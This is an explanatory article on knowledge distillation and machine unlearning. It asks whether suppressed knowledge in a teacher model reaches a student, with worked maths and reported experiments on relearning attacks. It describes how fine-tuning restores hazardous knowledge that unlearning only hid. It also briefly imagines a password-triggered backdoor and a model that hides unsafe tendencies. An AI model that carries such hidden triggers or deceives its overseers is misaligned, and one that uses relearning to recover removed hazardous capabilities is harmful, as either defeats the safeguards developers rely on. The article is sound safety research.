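# Whether a Teacher Model's Hidden Knowledge Reaches the Student in Distillation

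## Distillation, suppressed knowledge and how it is tested

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it largely to save money, since a small student costs less to run than the large teacher it imitates. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version.

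A student model learns by copying the teacher's outputs and does not normally receive the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights may hold knowledge that the outputs do not show. For example, a developer may have trained the teacher to stop answering questions about pathogens while the facts stay in its weights, or may leave pathogens out of the text the student learns from. Whether the student still learns these facts matters to anyone who wants to release a model without them.

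### What the student copies

A language model reads a stretch of text and computes one number, a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the teacher's logits are 6, 3 and 0.

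| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.950 | 0.665 |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.047 | 0.245 |
| cheese | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 raises the probability of "cheese" from about 0.2% to 9%. The order of the tokens stays the same and so, strictly, does the information, because multiplying the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities by $T$ gives the difference between their logits. But temperature changes how much each token counts in training. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that when a teacher is nearly always right and very confident, much of what it has learned is in the ratios between tiny probabilities, which hardly affect the student's training at temperature 1. Their example was an image classifier that gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller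 chance of being a carrot. Researchers call the information in such small probabilities dark knowledge.

A soft label trains the student on the teacher's whole distribution. A hard label is a single token, taken from the original text or sampled from the teacher's distribution. In the example, sampling at temperature 1 gives "Paris" 95% of the time and "cheese" about once in 420 draws, so a student that sees one sampled token per position learns very little about "cheese", whereas a soft label gives its exact probability every time. Lowering the temperature makes soft labels more like hard ones. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small students on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) and found that at a temperature of 0.1 the students' results no longer depended on which of three teachers had labelled the data.

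Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the 146-error network was trained without regularization. Hinton and colleagues also trained the large network on shifted copies of the digits but included none in the student's data. They concluded that the soft labels still passed on some of what the teacher had learned from the shifted copies.

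### The loss

To train the student, one needs a number that says how far its distribution $q$ lies from the teacher's distribution $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it grows when the student gives too little probability to a token that is plausible under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it grows when the student gives too much probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher. Take the teacher above at temperature 1. A student that cuts "Lyon" from 0.047 to 0.0001 and gives the difference to "Paris" has a forward KL of 0.25 and a reverse KL of only 0.05. A student that instead raises "cheese" to 0.10 at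 the expense of "Paris" has a forward KL of 0.09 and a reverse KL of 0.28. Both directions are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, which seldom happens, so the choice between them matters. One would expect forward KL to transfer a teacher's minor answers more faithfully. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used forward KL to distill models that had gone through unlearning. Minimizing forward KL is equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy with the soft labels, since the two differ only by a quantity that does not depend on the student.

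Hinton and colleagues got their best results from a weighted average of two terms, a ground-truth term and an imitation term:

$$L = \lambda \, \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, q^{(1)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, T^2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T)},\, q^{(T)}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ the correct hard label, and the superscripts give the temperature. The weight $\lambda$ on the ground truth generally worked best when it was considerably the lower of the two. The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance steady when the temperature changes. The gradient of the imitation term with respect to one of the student's logits $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At high temperature the difference $q_i - p_i$ itself shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, and the gradient becomes approximately

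$$\frac{1}{NT^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit, $N$ the number of tokens, and both sets of logits average zero. Without the correction, a higher temperature would quietly hand the training over to the ground-truth term.

That approximation also means that at high temperature the student matches the teacher's logits, including those of tokens the teacher rates as extremely unlikely. Hinton and colleagues noted that these very negative logits could be mostly noise, because the teacher's own training barely constrains them, but that they might also convey something useful about what the teacher has learned. If an unwanted subject leaves traces in a teacher's outputs, these logits are one place to look for them.

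The ground-truth term trains the student independently of the teacher. If the student's text contains a manual on the unwanted subject, the student learns the manual through this term, regardless of what the teacher has lost. To attribute a student's knowledge to its teacher, researchers have to drop the term or know exactly what the text contains.

### Suppression and removal

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject, the forget domain, while keeping everything else, the retain domain. The clean alternative is to filter the subject out of the training data and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead, and three of them recur in distillation experiments.

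Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains a model on the forget and retain text at once. Its loss is the retain loss minus the forget loss, so each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget text and better at predicting the retain text.

Entropy maximization (MaxEnt) trains the model to predict a uniform distribution on forget text, giving every token equal probability, and continues ordinary training on retain text.

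Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. At chosen layers, it pushes the activations for forget text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain text close to the original model's.

MaxEnt and GradDiff have the same purpose but produce different results. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal parts of English and Korean, then used each method to make it forget Korean. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4 after MaxEnt, about what random guessing over a vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens would give, and to 35.1 after GradDiff. A loss so much worse than guessing suggests that GradDiff trained the model to avoid the right tokens, rather than leaving it unable to predict them. Its performance on English hardly declined in either case.

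None of these losses looks at whether the knowledge has left the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) draws the line between removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, and suppression methods, which act on its outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put removal into a formula. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $Y$ be the answer. If $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, then $U$ has removed the fact only if

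$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

that is, if the weights after unlearning carry no information about $Y$. Had the true answer been 1949, the unlearned weights would have come out no different, apart from the randomness of training. Knowledge that fails this condition, although the model no longer shows it, is suppressed.

### Relearning attacks and the oracle

Nobody can compute that quantity for a large model, so researchers attack the model and check whether the suppressed knowledge returns. The standard attack is relearning, which is brief fine-tuning (further training) on the forget domain. A model that had only stopped showing the knowledge should recover it faster than a model that had lost it and must learn it again. Lee and colleagues ran the attack on their Korean models for 500 steps, about eight million tokens, at ten learning rates, and used the attacker's best result at each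 point.

Deeb and Roger objected that relearning time has no reliable baseline, since the number of steps cannot by itself show whether information was hidden or gone. One answer is to compare the unlearned model with an oracle model, which is trained from scratch on the same data with the forget domain filtered out. The oracle never learned that domain, so an unlearned model has to match its relearning speed. (The model trained on all the data, before any unlearning, is called the reference model.) *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to image classifiers and lists relearning time among the measurements that can distinguish an unlearned classifier from a retrained one. Oracles exist mainly for small models, because making one requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

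Deeb and Roger test unlearning without an oracle. They split a set of unrelated facts in two, unlearned all of them, fine-tuned the model on one part and tested it on the other. The fine-tuning could not have taught the tested facts, so any the model recovered must still have been in its weights. They applied GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, at strengths that reduced its accuracy elsewhere by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the fine-tuning restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning, less than 35% came back after GradDiff or training on wrong answers. Experiments that insert made-up facts and then delete them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

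Newer work finds the same weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used cyberattack questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.6% of them correctly. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, not far above chance, but fine-tuning on other questions from the set raised it back to 54.6%. RMU therefore left most of the hazardous knowledge recoverable, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples related to the forget domain fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not.

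Some newer methods resist fine-tuning much better. Xiao and colleagues combined techniques that keep the edit away from the directions in which a model's activations vary most, because fine-tuning restores those directions first. Their model scored 25.9% on the cyber questions before the attack and 31.6% after it, with general knowledge almost intact. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reports similar success with a related idea against ten epochs of fine-tuning. These results come from the developers' own tests and call for some caution, because Deeb and Roger searched widely over learning rates and training lengths and broke an earlier defence built specifically to resist fine-tuning.

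Resistance to attack can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned models recover little under attack only because unlearning has severely damaged their general behaviour. A relearning curve is therefore informative only alongside a measure of what the model can still do.

### Hidden in two ways, surviving in two ways

A teacher's hidden knowledge can be suppressed, as in the RMU model that regained its score on cyberattacks. It can also be withheld, meaning that the teacher would show it to anyone who asked, but the student's data never cover it. For example, an ordinary chatbot might be able to explain nerve agents while the student learns only from its answers about cooking.

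Evidence about withheld knowledge does not show what happens to suppressed knowledge. When knowledge is only withheld, the teacher itself is unchanged, so its soft labels on neighbouring inputs may reflect all that it has learned. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students trained on soft labels for part of a memorized list got some of the remaining items right. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs with no visible connection to it, also starts from a teacher whose trait is intact. Unlearning, by contrast, alters the teacher's outputs before the student learns from them, and a student that starts from random weights has no other source of information. A cautious developer may also combine the two methods by distilling an unlearned teacher on filtered text.

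Knowledge can survive distillation in two ways. The student may show it immediately, on a test with no further training, or it may show nothing but relearn the knowledge faster than a model that never had it. Suppose two students each score 25% on four-option questions, which is chance level, and after fifty steps of fine-tuning one scores 55% and the other 30%. If a model of the same size and general ability that never had the knowledge also reaches 30%, the knowledge survived in the first student but not the second, although no questionnaire could have distinguished them before fine-tuning. For a company that serves a model only through a chat window and doesn't allow fine-tuning, the initial score may be most of what matters, though prompts can sometimes bring out suppressed knowledge too. If the weights are public, relearning speed also matters, because anyone can fine-tune the model.

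## Why two models with the same outputs can hold different knowledge

When a student trains on soft labels alone, its finished weights $S$ depend only on its starting weights $W$, the training text $X$, the teacher's outputs $T(X)$ on that text, and the training run's random choices $R$, such as the order of the documents.

$$S = F\big(W,\; X,\; T(X),\; R\big)$$

The teacher's weights do not appear in the formula, so they can affect the student only by way of something that does.

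Suppose a developer has two teachers, one with suppressed knowledge of Korean and one that never saw any Korean, and both give exactly the same probabilities at every position of the training text. The developer trains one student from each, with the same random starting weights and the same document order. Every loss, gradient and update is then the same in both runs, so the two students end up with identical weights. They give the same answers, and they also relearn Korean at the same speed, because a relearning attack starts from the weights.

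Two teachers with identical outputs are guaranteed to produce identical students only if the students' starting weights don't depend on the teacher. If the developer instead makes each student from a copy of its teacher, the two runs start from different weights, and the students may differ.

### Three routes

Knowledge can therefore reach a student through its starting weights, through the text, or through a difference between the teacher's outputs and those of an ignorant model. Information theory turns this into a bound. Let $Y$ again be the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948 or 1949. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a set of data can add information about $Y$ that the data did not contain. The student is the result of such a computation, so

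$$I(S;Y) \;\le\; \underbrace{I(Y;X)}_{\text{text}} \;+\; \underbrace{I\big(Y;T(X)\mid X\big)}_{\text{teacher's outputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{I\big(Y;W\mid X,T(X)\big)}_{\text{starting weights}}$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the outputs term counts only the information that the outputs add to the text, and the starting-weights term counts only what the weights add to both. The starting-weights term is zero for a randomly initialized student, because random weights carry no information about the World Health Organization. The outputs term is zero if the teacher's outputs match those of a model without the fact, whichever year is the true one. If the text also carries no information about the year, the right-hand side is zero and the student cannot hold the fact.

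The mutual information formula suits facts better than skills. The rules of multiplication, for example, could not have been different, so there is no uncertainty about them to measure. Comparing two identical training runs works for both facts and skills.

The bound can prove that a student lacks a fact but not that it has one. Text and outputs may contain information that the student never extracts, just as a reader without the key learns nothing from an encrypted manual. The argument shows that a teacher that suppresses its knowledge and one that lacks it produce the same student if they give the same outputs on the text. If the text explains how to make nerve agents, the student may still learn this with either teacher.

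Developers often have the teacher write the training text, so the teacher also influences which subjects come up. The argument still holds, but the two teachers must now match in what they write as well as in how they label it.

### What exact agreement requires

With soft labels, the two teachers have exactly the same outputs only if they give the same probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. If they agree only on the most likely answer, they could still differ in their dark knowledge.

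Real models agree only approximately, and small differences add up over a long text. If the student trains on hard labels sampled from the teacher, and the suppressed and ignorant teachers differ by a KL divergence of only 0.0001 per token, the total divergence over a billion tokens is 100,000. A single yes-or-no fact takes about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2). A statistician who had both teachers' probabilities could therefore tell from the labels, with near certainty, which teacher produced them. With soft labels, a single differing probability would be enough. Only experiments can show whether a student trained by gradient descent turns such faint differences into knowledge of Korean.

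It is also unclear which ignorant model the teacher's outputs should match. Training involves chance, so two oracles trained on the same filtered data differ a little. *Unlearning* research usually compares a model with a single oracle, but *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. By that standard, a teacher matches if its outputs fall within the normal spread of ignorant models. This is more realistic than requiring exact equality, but it no longer guarantees identical students.

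Two teachers can agree exactly on the training text and still differ by any amount on other inputs. For example, a suppressed teacher might explain nerve agents to anyone who typed a certain password. A fresh student would learn nothing from this if the training text contained neither the password nor anything like it, and if the password left no trace in the teacher's other outputs.

### The oracle-matching experiment

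Lee and colleagues tested the starting-weights route directly. Many unlearning methods fine-tune a model until its outputs resemble those of a model that never saw the forget domain. To see what would happen if such a method succeeded completely, Lee and colleagues trained an oracle, a model that never saw the domain, and taught a model that knew the domain to copy the oracle.

They did this in two settings, the English and Korean one and an arithmetic one. In the arithmetic setting, the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The problems were written both as bare equations and as short word problems, with numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. All the models were scaled-down versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google.

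| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 100 million | about 300 million |
| Reference model's training | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text, mixed 1:3 |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps on addition, subtraction and English text, mixed 1:7 |
| Text for matching the oracle | English and Korean, mixed 1:1 | all four operations and English text, mixed 1:3 |
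| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text |

The 1:7 mixture gives the arithmetic oracle about as much addition and subtraction data as the reference model had. English text replaces the multiplication and division data.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students on the oracle's soft labels, using forward KL. One started from the reference model's weights, so it already knew Korean or multiplication, depending on the setting, and the other started from random weights. Both students trained on the same text from the forget and retain domains. In both settings, both students' losses fell close to zero. On Korean text, the student that had started out knowing Korean gave nearly the same poor predictions as a model that had never seen the language.

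Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning attack at ten learning rates, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and counted the best result, as they had in their tests of unlearned Korean models. A rate that is too low barely changes a model and one that is too high ruins it, so either could make a model look resistant when it is not. This attack is stronger than those in most unlearning research. Even the arithmetic oracle, which had never been trained on multiplication, reached about 50% under it. The attack on the language models was still short compared with their original training, since eight million tokens is less than 1% of the Korean text used to train the reference model.

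The student that started from the reference model relearned the forget domain quickly in both settings. The fresh student and the oracle relearned it slowly, at about the same speed. The gap appeared at every learning rate and in the comparison of best results.

Both students had the same text, teacher and teacher outputs, so only their starting weights can explain the difference. The reference model had retained knowledge of Korean after training that removed almost every visible sign of it.

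The experiment also gives evidence about whether the student can learn from the distillation text itself. Half of the text that the fresh student read was Korean. Its loss had no ground-truth term and rewarded only copying the oracle's guesses, but the Korean text still affected its updates and could in principle have taught it something about the language. The student relearned Korean about as slowly as an oracle that had never read any, so the Korean text on its own seems to have taught it very little. The result would probably be different with a ground-truth term.

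### How training leaves knowledge in place

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and answers an input $x$ with $a \cdot b \cdot x$. The reference model has learned that the right answer to $x = 1$ is 3, with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. It is then trained to answer 0, as an ignorant model would. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so at first $a$ falls three times as fast as $b$. With small steps, training ends at $a = 0$ and $b \approx 2.83$, and the model answers 0 to every input. A model that never learned the answer might have $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$, which also gives 0 for every input.

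An attacker then trains both models to answer 3, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 3)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the suppressed model answers 2.4 and the ignorant one answers 0.003. The ignorant model needs sixteen steps to get past 2.4. Suppression set one weight to zero but left the other almost unchanged, so a single step is enough to recover most of the answer.

Bruce Lee, first author of the oracle-matching work, gives much the same explanation for large models in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that a network learns weights that help with prediction, and that the same weights end up supporting many behaviours instead of each capability being stored in its own part of the network. Most unlearning methods barely change these weights, so fine-tuning can reduce the loss most easily by reconnecting the old structure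 to the outputs. Lee admits that he has no formal argument for why this must happen, and bases the claim on the consistent results of unlearning experiments.

*Erased, but Not Gone* treats a model as two parts, one that computes an internal representation of the input and a final layer that turns the representation into a prediction. The predictions can suggest that the model has forgotten information that can still be recovered from the representation. In the two-weight model, $b$ corresponds to the representation and $a$ to the final layer.

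Lee suspects that no method will robustly remove knowledge from a finished model with little compute, and that the only things that work are never learning it or damaging the weights badly enough to destroy the structure behind it. He considers damage necessary but not sufficient, which matters for students whose weights are only partly randomized. But the experiment shows only that training a model to produce the right outputs fails to remove knowledge, even when the outputs are nearly perfect. Methods that edit a model's internal activations directly need not fail for the same reason. The method by Xiao and colleagues, which works on the activations, largely withstood fine-tuning in their own tests, which is evidence against Lee's conclusion.

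Lee also offers an explanation, which he calls speculative, for why fresh students don't acquire the teacher's hidden capabilities. He suggests that networks fill in the space between their training examples. A fresh student builds its structure only from the teacher's outputs, and a hidden capability may lie outside the space those outputs cover, where the student could reach it only by extrapolating. This is plausible for Korean, which nobody could work out from English. It is less reassuring when the hidden knowledge lies between things the student does learn, because filling in the space would then lead the student towards it.

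Lee also extends the idea to deception. If a model behaves safely but hides unsafe tendencies, he expects that distilling it into a fresh student would be more likely to produce a model that is actually safe, since the student would learn only the visible behaviour. The three-route argument supports this as long as the deceptive model's outputs on the training text match those of an honest one. Nobody has an honest version of the model to compare it with, and Lee reports no experiment on a deceptive model.

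### Judging a model by its outputs

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that the field treats closeness to a retrained oracle's outputs as the ground truth for unlearning, but that a model can score well on this measure while still holding the knowledge it was meant to forget. The study trained small and medium-sized open models on invented facts, some to forget and some to keep, and built each oracle by rerunning the same training without the facts to forget. Including facts to keep prevented a method from passing by returning the model to its state before the training, since that would erase those facts too. A model reset this way has a loss of 6.6 on the facts to keep, compared with the oracle's 2.4.

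In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student made from the reference model would have scored almost perfectly on closeness to the oracle, but it failed under attack. So even a near-perfect match with a truly ignorant model is not enough to support what Lee calls an inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the knowledge to do harm.

*UNO* (2025) ran relearning tests on image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture, and compared them with a retrained oracle after the same number of updates. On MNIST's handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the oracle did. On CelebA's celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced more. The models' behaviour immediately after unlearning did not predict which way the result would go. The MNIST result shows that an oracle's relearning speed is not the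 lowest possible, since unlearning can leave a model slower to learn the images than one that never had the knowledge.

### Limits of the experiment

The models were small. The language reference model was trained on two billion tokens, whereas Google trained Gemma 2 2B, itself small by current standards, on about two trillion. Models with equal outputs can have different weights, and this should hold at any size. It is less certain that a larger fresh student would relearn as slowly, because a larger model with more general ability may pick up a missing subject faster whether or not it had learned it before.

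The domains were also unusually easy to separate. English and Korean share neither a script nor much vocabulary, so an oracle trained on English is clearly ignorant of Korean. Multiplication is closer to addition, and the same pattern appeared there, which is somewhat reassuring. Dangerous biology overlaps much more with ordinary medicine, and where subjects overlap, even an oracle may know part of what it should not. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a model trained on everything except the forget set still answered a considerable share of the forget questions correctly, including some that seem hard to guess. The study attributes this to the remaining data resembling the forget data closely enough for the model to infer some answers. A fresh student of such an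 oracle could do the same without receiving any hidden knowledge.

The student made from the reference model was fully pretrained before the matching began, while the fresh student had no pretraining. Part of the first student's advantage could therefore come from longer training in general rather than from Korean in particular. A third student, pretrained on English and a language other than Korean and then matched to the oracle, would have separated the two explanations. Knowledge of Korean is still the more likely cause, because the attack trained the models on Korean and the reference model had already been trained on a billion tokens of it.

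Finally, the teacher in this experiment had no knowledge of the subject, so its outputs could not reveal anything suppressed. A developer who wants to remove a subject from an existing model has no such teacher and must use an unlearned one, whose outputs only approximate an oracle's.

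## Fresh students taught by an unlearned teacher

A developer can make such an imperfect teacher with little compute by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the model itself. Lee and colleagues tested whether a student of that teacher ends up with as little knowledge of the forget domain as a model never trained on it. In their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer first suppresses the forget domain in a trained model, then trains a new model of the same architecture, from random weights, on the suppressed model's soft labels.

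Unlearning took fewer updates than distillation. In the arithmetic setting, the model was pretrained for 1,000 updates, and ten updates of GradDiff or MaxEnt then cut its accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to between 1% and 2%. In the language setting these two methods took 100 updates, and RMU took 500 in both settings. Distillation took as many updates as the original pretraining and used the same text, including the forget domain. The student's loss was forward KL alone, at temperature 1.

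The procedure therefore saves little computation compared with retraining on filtered data, but it saves much of the labelling. Filtering requires deciding whether every document belongs to the forget domain. Unlearning needs only some examples of the domain, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data by Lee and colleagues' count, and the distillation text needs no labels.

### Relearning after distillation

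Lee and colleagues trained six students, one for each combination of the three unlearning methods and two settings. They ran the same relearning attack on every student, its teacher and a model trained on filtered data. All six students relearned the forget domain more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as the filtered model. The gap between students and teachers appeared both at the attacker's best learning rate and in the average over all ten rates.

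The students never received the structure that unlearning had left in their teachers' weights. In the successful cases, neither the Korean text nor the unlearned teacher's outputs made up for its absence.

The good result for GradDiff is a little surprising, because a student could in principle infer the correct tokens by inverting the teacher's labels. The GradDiff teacher's loss on Korean corresponds to a probability of less than one in a quadrillion for the correct token, compared with about one in 256,000 for a uniform guess. A token that the teacher gives almost no probability is therefore quite likely to be the right one.

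Forward KL at temperature 1 barely penalizes the student for failing to copy the teacher's extremely low probability for an avoided token. If the student gives that token the uniform probability of one in 256,000 and otherwise copies the teacher, its loss at that position rises by only about 0.000004. At a high temperature, the student would instead learn to match the teacher's logits, and the extremely negative ones would strongly affect the loss. The robustness of GradDiff's students may therefore depend partly on the temperature, which Lee's team did not vary.

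### The RMU teacher in arithmetic

The student of the RMU teacher did worst in arithmetic. It relearned multiplication and division clearly more slowly than its teacher, but much faster than the filtered model. Lee and colleagues point to the quality of the teacher. After unlearning, the RMU teacher solved 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Before unlearning, the model solved about 87% of each.

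Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method, and RMU gave a poor trade-off at all of them, so its poor result does not come from one bad setting. The table compares the two methods at settings that left similar accuracy on the forget domain.

| MaxEnt: × and ÷ | MaxEnt: + and − | RMU: × and ÷ | RMU: + and − |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 86.0% | 13.8% | 68.0% |
| 5.3% | 83.0% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
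| 1.8% | 80.8% | 2.5% | 44.3% |

To suppress multiplication as thoroughly as MaxEnt did, RMU had to destroy about half of the model's ability to add and subtract. One likely reason is that RMU scrambles the activations in the middle layers (the fifth to the eleventh of fourteen) without controlling what the later layers do with them. MaxEnt, by contrast, sets a target for the output probabilities, which the student copies.

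A teacher that scores 6.8% could still teach multiplication, because accuracy counts only the answers the teacher gives, while the student also trains on the probabilities of all the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each number is a single token and the prompt is "7 × 8 =". A teacher that never learned multiplication might give 1% to each of a hundred possible answers. A weakly suppressed teacher might give 6% to 54 and 5% to 56. It would answer 54, which is wrong, but it gives the correct answer five times the probability that the first teacher does.

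If the same thing happens on 8 × 9 and 12 × 11, with the extra probability always on the correct product, the student can match the teacher only by working out or memorizing which product is correct. There are only 400 products of two numbers up to 20, and the student trains on each one many times. Once it has learned which product gets the extra probability, an attacker only needs to increase that probability, which takes much less training than teaching multiplication from scratch.

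The student's training loss depends strongly on how much probability the teacher still gives the right answer. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student gives it 1%, with the other answers in proportion, the student's forward KL at that position is 0.041. If the teacher gives it 1.1%, the KL is only 0.00005. The excess over chance is forty times smaller, but the KL is more than 800 times smaller, because for small differences it grows roughly with the square of the gap. This helps explain why a student can fail to pick up faint differences that a statistician could easily detect. It also means that better suppression reduces the leak more than proportionally.

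The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Lee and colleagues only suggest a link between the teacher's trade-off and the student's robustness, and they base it mainly on one weak teacher. That teacher kept more multiplication than the others and also lost more addition. The leftover multiplication is the more plausible cause, because damage to addition should make multiplication harder to relearn. Lee and colleagues could have settled the matter by distilling a student from each model in the table. A MaxEnt teacher that kept 12.8% on the forget domain and 86% on the rest would have shown whether leftover knowledge alone can weaken a student.

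RMU's trade-off was also poor on the language task. Its gentlest setting raised the loss on Korean only from 3.5 to 7.3, and its harshest raised the loss on English from 4.9 to 9.9. Yet Lee and colleagues single out only the arithmetic student as weak. A few hundred products may be much easier to reconstruct from faint traces than a whole language.

Stronger suppression is not always better, because it can damage the teacher's general knowledge, and a student can copy that damage. *DUET* (2026) tested a teacher unlearned with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set as GradDiff does but has no retain term to preserve other knowledge. A student that copied this teacher on both forget and retain data lost much of its general knowledge and did not forget well either. Copying the teacher only on the forget data worked better, though still less well than *DUET*'s own method, which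 suppresses the teacher through instructions in its prompt. But copying only on the forget data requires a student that already has general ability. A fresh student learns everything from its teacher, so it also inherits any damage unlearning did to the retain domain.

### Where suppression does not reach

Lee's team also tried the method on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the model into another small one, which quickly relearned the ability under attack. The team mentioned this result only in passing and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is the clearest sign that the success with Korean may not be typical.

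Trees are hard to separate from the rest of a children's story. A story about a bird building a nest, or a kite that gets stuck in the park, may never mention a tree and so lie outside the forget domain, but the teacher's soft labels for the next word can still give a good deal of probability to "tree" or "branch". English text has no similar places where a Korean word is a likely next word. The student could also have relearned quickly because a model that can tell stories about birds needs little extra training to write about trees. Lee's team says that a model trained on filtered stories would not have relearned so quickly, which counts against that explanation.

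Unlearning methods use examples to determine what to suppress, and they can pick up the wrong distinction. Lee and colleagues had trouble unlearning with the original forget and retain texts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, especially in biology. They suspected that the two collections differed in many superficial ways, so a model could tell them apart by style and do well on the unlearning objective while still answering the benchmark's questions. They had another language model write questions and answers from both collections, so that the main remaining difference was the subject.

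Distillation would pass such a mistake on to the student. Suppose a teacher produces noise on text that looks like a virology paper but predicts normally when a forum post discusses the same procedure. A student that trains on the forum post learns the procedure from the teacher's soft labels. The multiple-choice questions usually used to test unlearning may not reveal the gap, because the student's training text is far larger and more varied than any test and will contain contexts that neither the developer's examples nor the benchmark covers.

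### Ground-truth terms

The distillation text can include material from the forget domain, as it did in Lee and colleagues' main experiments with Korean and arithmetic. This did little harm in the best cases, because the students' loss had no ground-truth term.

With the temperature at 1, the effect of adding such a term is easy to work out. Let $d$ be the distribution of the token that really comes next in the text, $p$ the teacher's distribution, $q$ the student's and $\lambda$ the weight of the ground-truth term. The two cross-entropies combine into one:

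$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(d,q) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\lambda d + (1-\lambda)p,\; q\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $q = \lambda d + (1-\lambda)p$, so the ideal student is a mixture of the text and the teacher.

Suppose the text says that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and count "1948" as one token. The teacher has gone through MaxEnt and gives each of its 256,000 tokens the same probability. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal student gives "1948" a probability of 10% and every other token about 0.00035%. The correct answer is then about 28,000 times as likely as any other, so a student that always picks its most likely token will get it right. The teacher's unlearning hardly matters because a flat distribution doesn't favor any wrong answer over the one in the text.

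A teacher that refuses to answer would make the same leak harder to see. If it gives 99% probability to the opening of a refusal, the ideal student refuses about nine times in ten and gives the answer the rest of the time. That student would have learned the answer from the text and learned from the teacher to suppress it. Real students fall short of this ideal and may learn little from a fact that appears only once in a large text, but they would probably learn a subject covered in thousands of documents, even with a small $\lambda$.

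Dropping the ground-truth term removes this leak. Keeping it only for harmless text would also work, but the developer would then have to label all the text, which Unlearn-and-Distill avoids. Training the student afterwards on ordinary text that includes the forget domain would cause the same leak, and a developer might easily do this to make up for the ability that the teacher lost.

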